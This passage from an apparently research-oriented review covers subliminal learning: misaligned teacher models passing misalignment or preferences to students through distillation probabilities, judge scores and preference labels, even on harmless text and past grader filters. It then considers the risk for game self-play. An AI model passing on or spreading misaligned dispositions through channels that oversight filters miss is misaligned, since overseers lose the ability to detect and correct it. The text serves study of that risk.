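Some of the signal can be as simple as a preference for certain numbers. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) tested this with Pythia-160M, a very small language model, by replacing every number in the teacher's lists with a random draw, weighted by how often the teacher had used each number to begin a list. The new lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer, so much of the effect didn't depend on the order of the numbers. However, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling the numbers within each answer destroyed the signal in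 Cloud and colleagues' experiments. The experiments used different models, and nobody has yet reconciled the two results.

### A teacher that only gives scores

In these experiments, the teacher wrote the training text. Askin and colleagues separated writing the text from supervising the student by comparing SFT with two kinds of distillation, in which a student learns from a teacher's probabilities. In off-policy distillation, the student is given text it didn't write and learns to match the teacher's probability for every possible next token. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text, and the teacher supplies only its probability for each token the student chose.

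On-policy distillation works much like RL with a separate advantage for each token,

Aₜ = log p_T(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log p_S(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

If the student gave its chosen token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher would have given it 0.4, the advantage is +0.69, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher would have given it 0.1, the advantage is −0.69. (The exact gradient weights each token by the total for the whole answer, but Askin and colleagues used a token-level estimate.)

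Askin and colleagues made each teacher by fine-tuning a model on one of their 12 sets of bad answers. Each student started from the same original model as its teacher and trained on 240 harmless prompts covering 29 subjects, with up to five answers to each. For SFT and off-policy distillation, a grader discarded any teacher answer that scored below 60 for alignment or coherence. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method. They tested the students on all 12 kinds of question, using the usual cut-off of 30 for misalignment.

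| Model or method | Who writes the text | What the teacher supplies | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned teacher | n/a | n/a | 52.1% | 49.8% | 46.5% |
| SFT | Teacher | Finished answers | 29.8% | 27.1% | 26.3% |
| Off-policy distillation | Teacher | Probabilities for all possible next tokens | 39.9% | 39.7% | 36.0% |
| On-policy distillation | Student | Probability of each token the student chose | 41.2% | 38.9% | 36.5% |

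Students that wrote all their own text became more misaligned than those that copied the teacher's answers. This may be because the students occasionally wrote something harmful and the teacher's scores reinforced it. To test this, Askin and colleagues had a grader remove any student answer it scored below 60 before each update. The filter discarded 15% to 20% of the answers but barely changed the misalignment rates, which were 39.6% with the filter and 39.3% without it for Llama, 37.6% and 36.8% for Qwen, and 33.8% and 34.4% for OLMo.

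An answer can score 60 and still contain mildly bad advice, and a student's answers may get worse as training proceeds. To avoid both problems, Askin and colleagues ran another experiment in which the original, aligned model wrote all the answers before training began. They then ran off-policy distillation on that text with a misaligned teacher. The students became about as misaligned as those trained on the teacher's own text.

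### Where misalignment spreads, and how much

The teacher and the text had different effects. In the next experiment, a Qwen teacher misaligned on one task supplied the probabilities, and either that teacher or a model misaligned on another task wrote the text. The last four columns show the student's misalignment rate on different kinds of question.

| Teacher's task | Writer's task | Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | Medical advice | Financial tutoring |
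|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | Medical tutoring | 65.2% | 25.8% | 74.8% | 45.2% |
| Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | 61.5% | 26.5% | 76.0% | 42.8% |
| Sports summaries | Medical tutoring | 5.0% | 19.5% | 20.8% | 5.8% |
| Sports summaries | Sports summaries | 8.5% | 24.5% | 22.2% | 10.5% |

Changing the teacher changed both the overall rate and the questions on which the student went wrong, while changing the writer made little difference, even when the writer came from a different model family. With a misaligned Qwen teacher, students averaged 62.4% when Qwen wrote the text, 59.9% when OLMo did and 58.9% when Llama did. It therefore seems to matter more that the student shares an origin with the teacher, which supplies the probabilities, than with the writer.

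The subject of the text strongly affected how much misalignment passed to the student. Askin and colleagues compared the 240 broad prompts with 7,500 mathematics problems. They used Llama and measured misalignment on four kinds of medical and sports questions. On-policy distillation produced a misalignment rate of 67.2% with the broad prompts and 24.5% with mathematics, even though the mathematics run had about six times as many answers. They suggest that mathematics gives the teacher and student fewer places to diverge.

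But even mathematical text could pass on some misalignment. In a smaller experiment, student models learned to match a misaligned teacher's probabilities on the correct solutions supplied with 2,000 math problems. Their misalignment rate reached 21.8%, compared with 6.7% for the original Llama model.

An aligned teacher can also realign a misaligned student using harmful text. Askin and colleagues ran off-policy distillation on the bad answers that had misaligned their students, with the original model as the teacher. Misalignment fell from 75.3% to 3.3% for Llama and from 70.1% to 0.4% for Qwen. Harmful text is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for misalignment in distillation, although it causes misalignment when a model simply learns to reproduce it.

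Askin and colleagues also used LoRA throughout, so Feng and colleagues' finding about full fine-tuning is a reason for caution here too.

### From token scores to game results

These experiments are closer to the reward hypothesis than any others so far, because the same text can push a student in opposite directions depending on the scores attached to it. But the scores come from a misaligned model's probabilities, not from an opponent's loss.

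On-policy distillation moves the student towards the teacher by about

α Aₜ (δ · gₜ) ≈ α Aₜ²

for each token, where gₜ is the gradient for that token. A square can't be negative. If the teacher prefers a token more than the student does, training makes it more likely, and if the teacher prefers it less, training makes it less likely. Either way, the student moves towards the teacher, and this is as true of a step in a proof as of a threat.

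For a game, the advantage A comes from the result, and the corresponding movement is

α A (δ · g(τ)).

There is no misaligned teacher here, so δ now stands for the changes that would make this model misaligned. Training on a winning transcript pushes the model in that direction only if a misaligned version would have been more likely to write it. If winning is unrelated to what a misaligned version would write, these pushes cancel on average.

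In the example with 7 and 3, if a game gives an advantage of +1 for writing 7 and −1 for writing 3, the average push towards the misaligned model is 0.5 × 0.182 + 0.5 × 0.223 ≈ +0.20. If the game rewards 3 instead, the push is −0.20. Harmless-looking moves could therefore strengthen a bad disposition if the rules happen to reward moves that a misaligned version would prefer, but the rules could equally reward the opposite moves and weaken it.

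Token scores also provide far more frequent feedback than game results. With a limit of 256 tokens per answer, 1,200 answers can receive up to 307,200 scores, while 1,200 games give 1,200 results, each carrying at most about one bit of information. This difference does not by itself show that a single number per episode is too little to pass on a trait.

However, Kim and Choi (2026) found in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* that a judge's scores alone can sometimes pass its preference to a student model. They used GRPO to train two small student models, with 1 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, to write lists of numbers or invented words. The judge was a copy of the student's original model that they had prompted or fine-tuned to prefer an animal. It gave only one score per list, the log-probability it assigned to that list. Kim and Choi compared each student with one whose judge preferred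 a different animal. Of 46 usable combinations of model, judge, text and animals, 17 showed a clear shift towards the judge's preference.

The shifts were small, typically a few percent in the relative likelihood of two animals' names, and they rarely changed the student's answers. Judges that favoured harsh answers also moved a Qwen student's description of itself towards harshness, but the choices implied by its probabilities changed by less than one percentage point.

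Kim and Choi then tested which part of the score mattered by scoring every list with both judges and using the average as the reward. This removed only the difference between the two animals. In both combinations they tried, the students changed about as much overall as before, but the trait no longer transferred. The amount of feedback was the same, so its density can't explain the transfer, which happened only when the score contained information about the judge's preference.

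Preference labels can have a similar effect. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral student write five number lists for each prompt and a biased judge select the best and worst. Training on these choices moved the student towards the judge's favourite animal, and swapping the labels moved it away, although the results weren't consistent for every animal. They describe the label as one bit per sample. Selecting an ordered pair from five lists can carry up to log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits, but that is still much less than a written answer can carry.

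The outcome of Liar's Poker comes from comparing a bid with the digits in the players' hands. That calculation doesn't use a model's preferences, so Kim and Choi's result doesn't show that winning could pass on a disposition through harmless text. The opponent's choices do affect who wins, so its traits could in principle influence the outcome. In self-play, though, the opponent starts with no trait that the learner lacks.

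Some contests do depend on a model's judgement. In El and Zou's experiments, a model simulated the audience, so its incidental preferences could have affected which messages the trained models learned. But it came from a different family than the trained models, and Kim and Choi detected no transfer from a judge of another family. Transfer would be a greater concern if a developer used a copy of the trained model to judge debates.

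A model might also pick up misalignment from training on another model's games. Li et al. and He et al. both began with SFT on games that stronger models had played. If such a model were misaligned and closely related to the student, its ordinary moves might pass on some of that misalignment, whether or not the game was zero-sum.

The transcript hypothesis has to cover transcripts in which a reader would see no harm. It then becomes the narrower claim that a disposition spreads through the tokens that training makes more or less likely, even if those tokens look meaningless. This claim alone predicts very little, because every training update changes token probabilities. To test it in Liar's Poker, researchers could compare the probabilities that the original model and a misaligned copy assign to winning and losing transcripts. If the misaligned copy favoured winning transcripts more than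 the original did, even in games with no visible deceit, training on wins could push the original towards misalignment.
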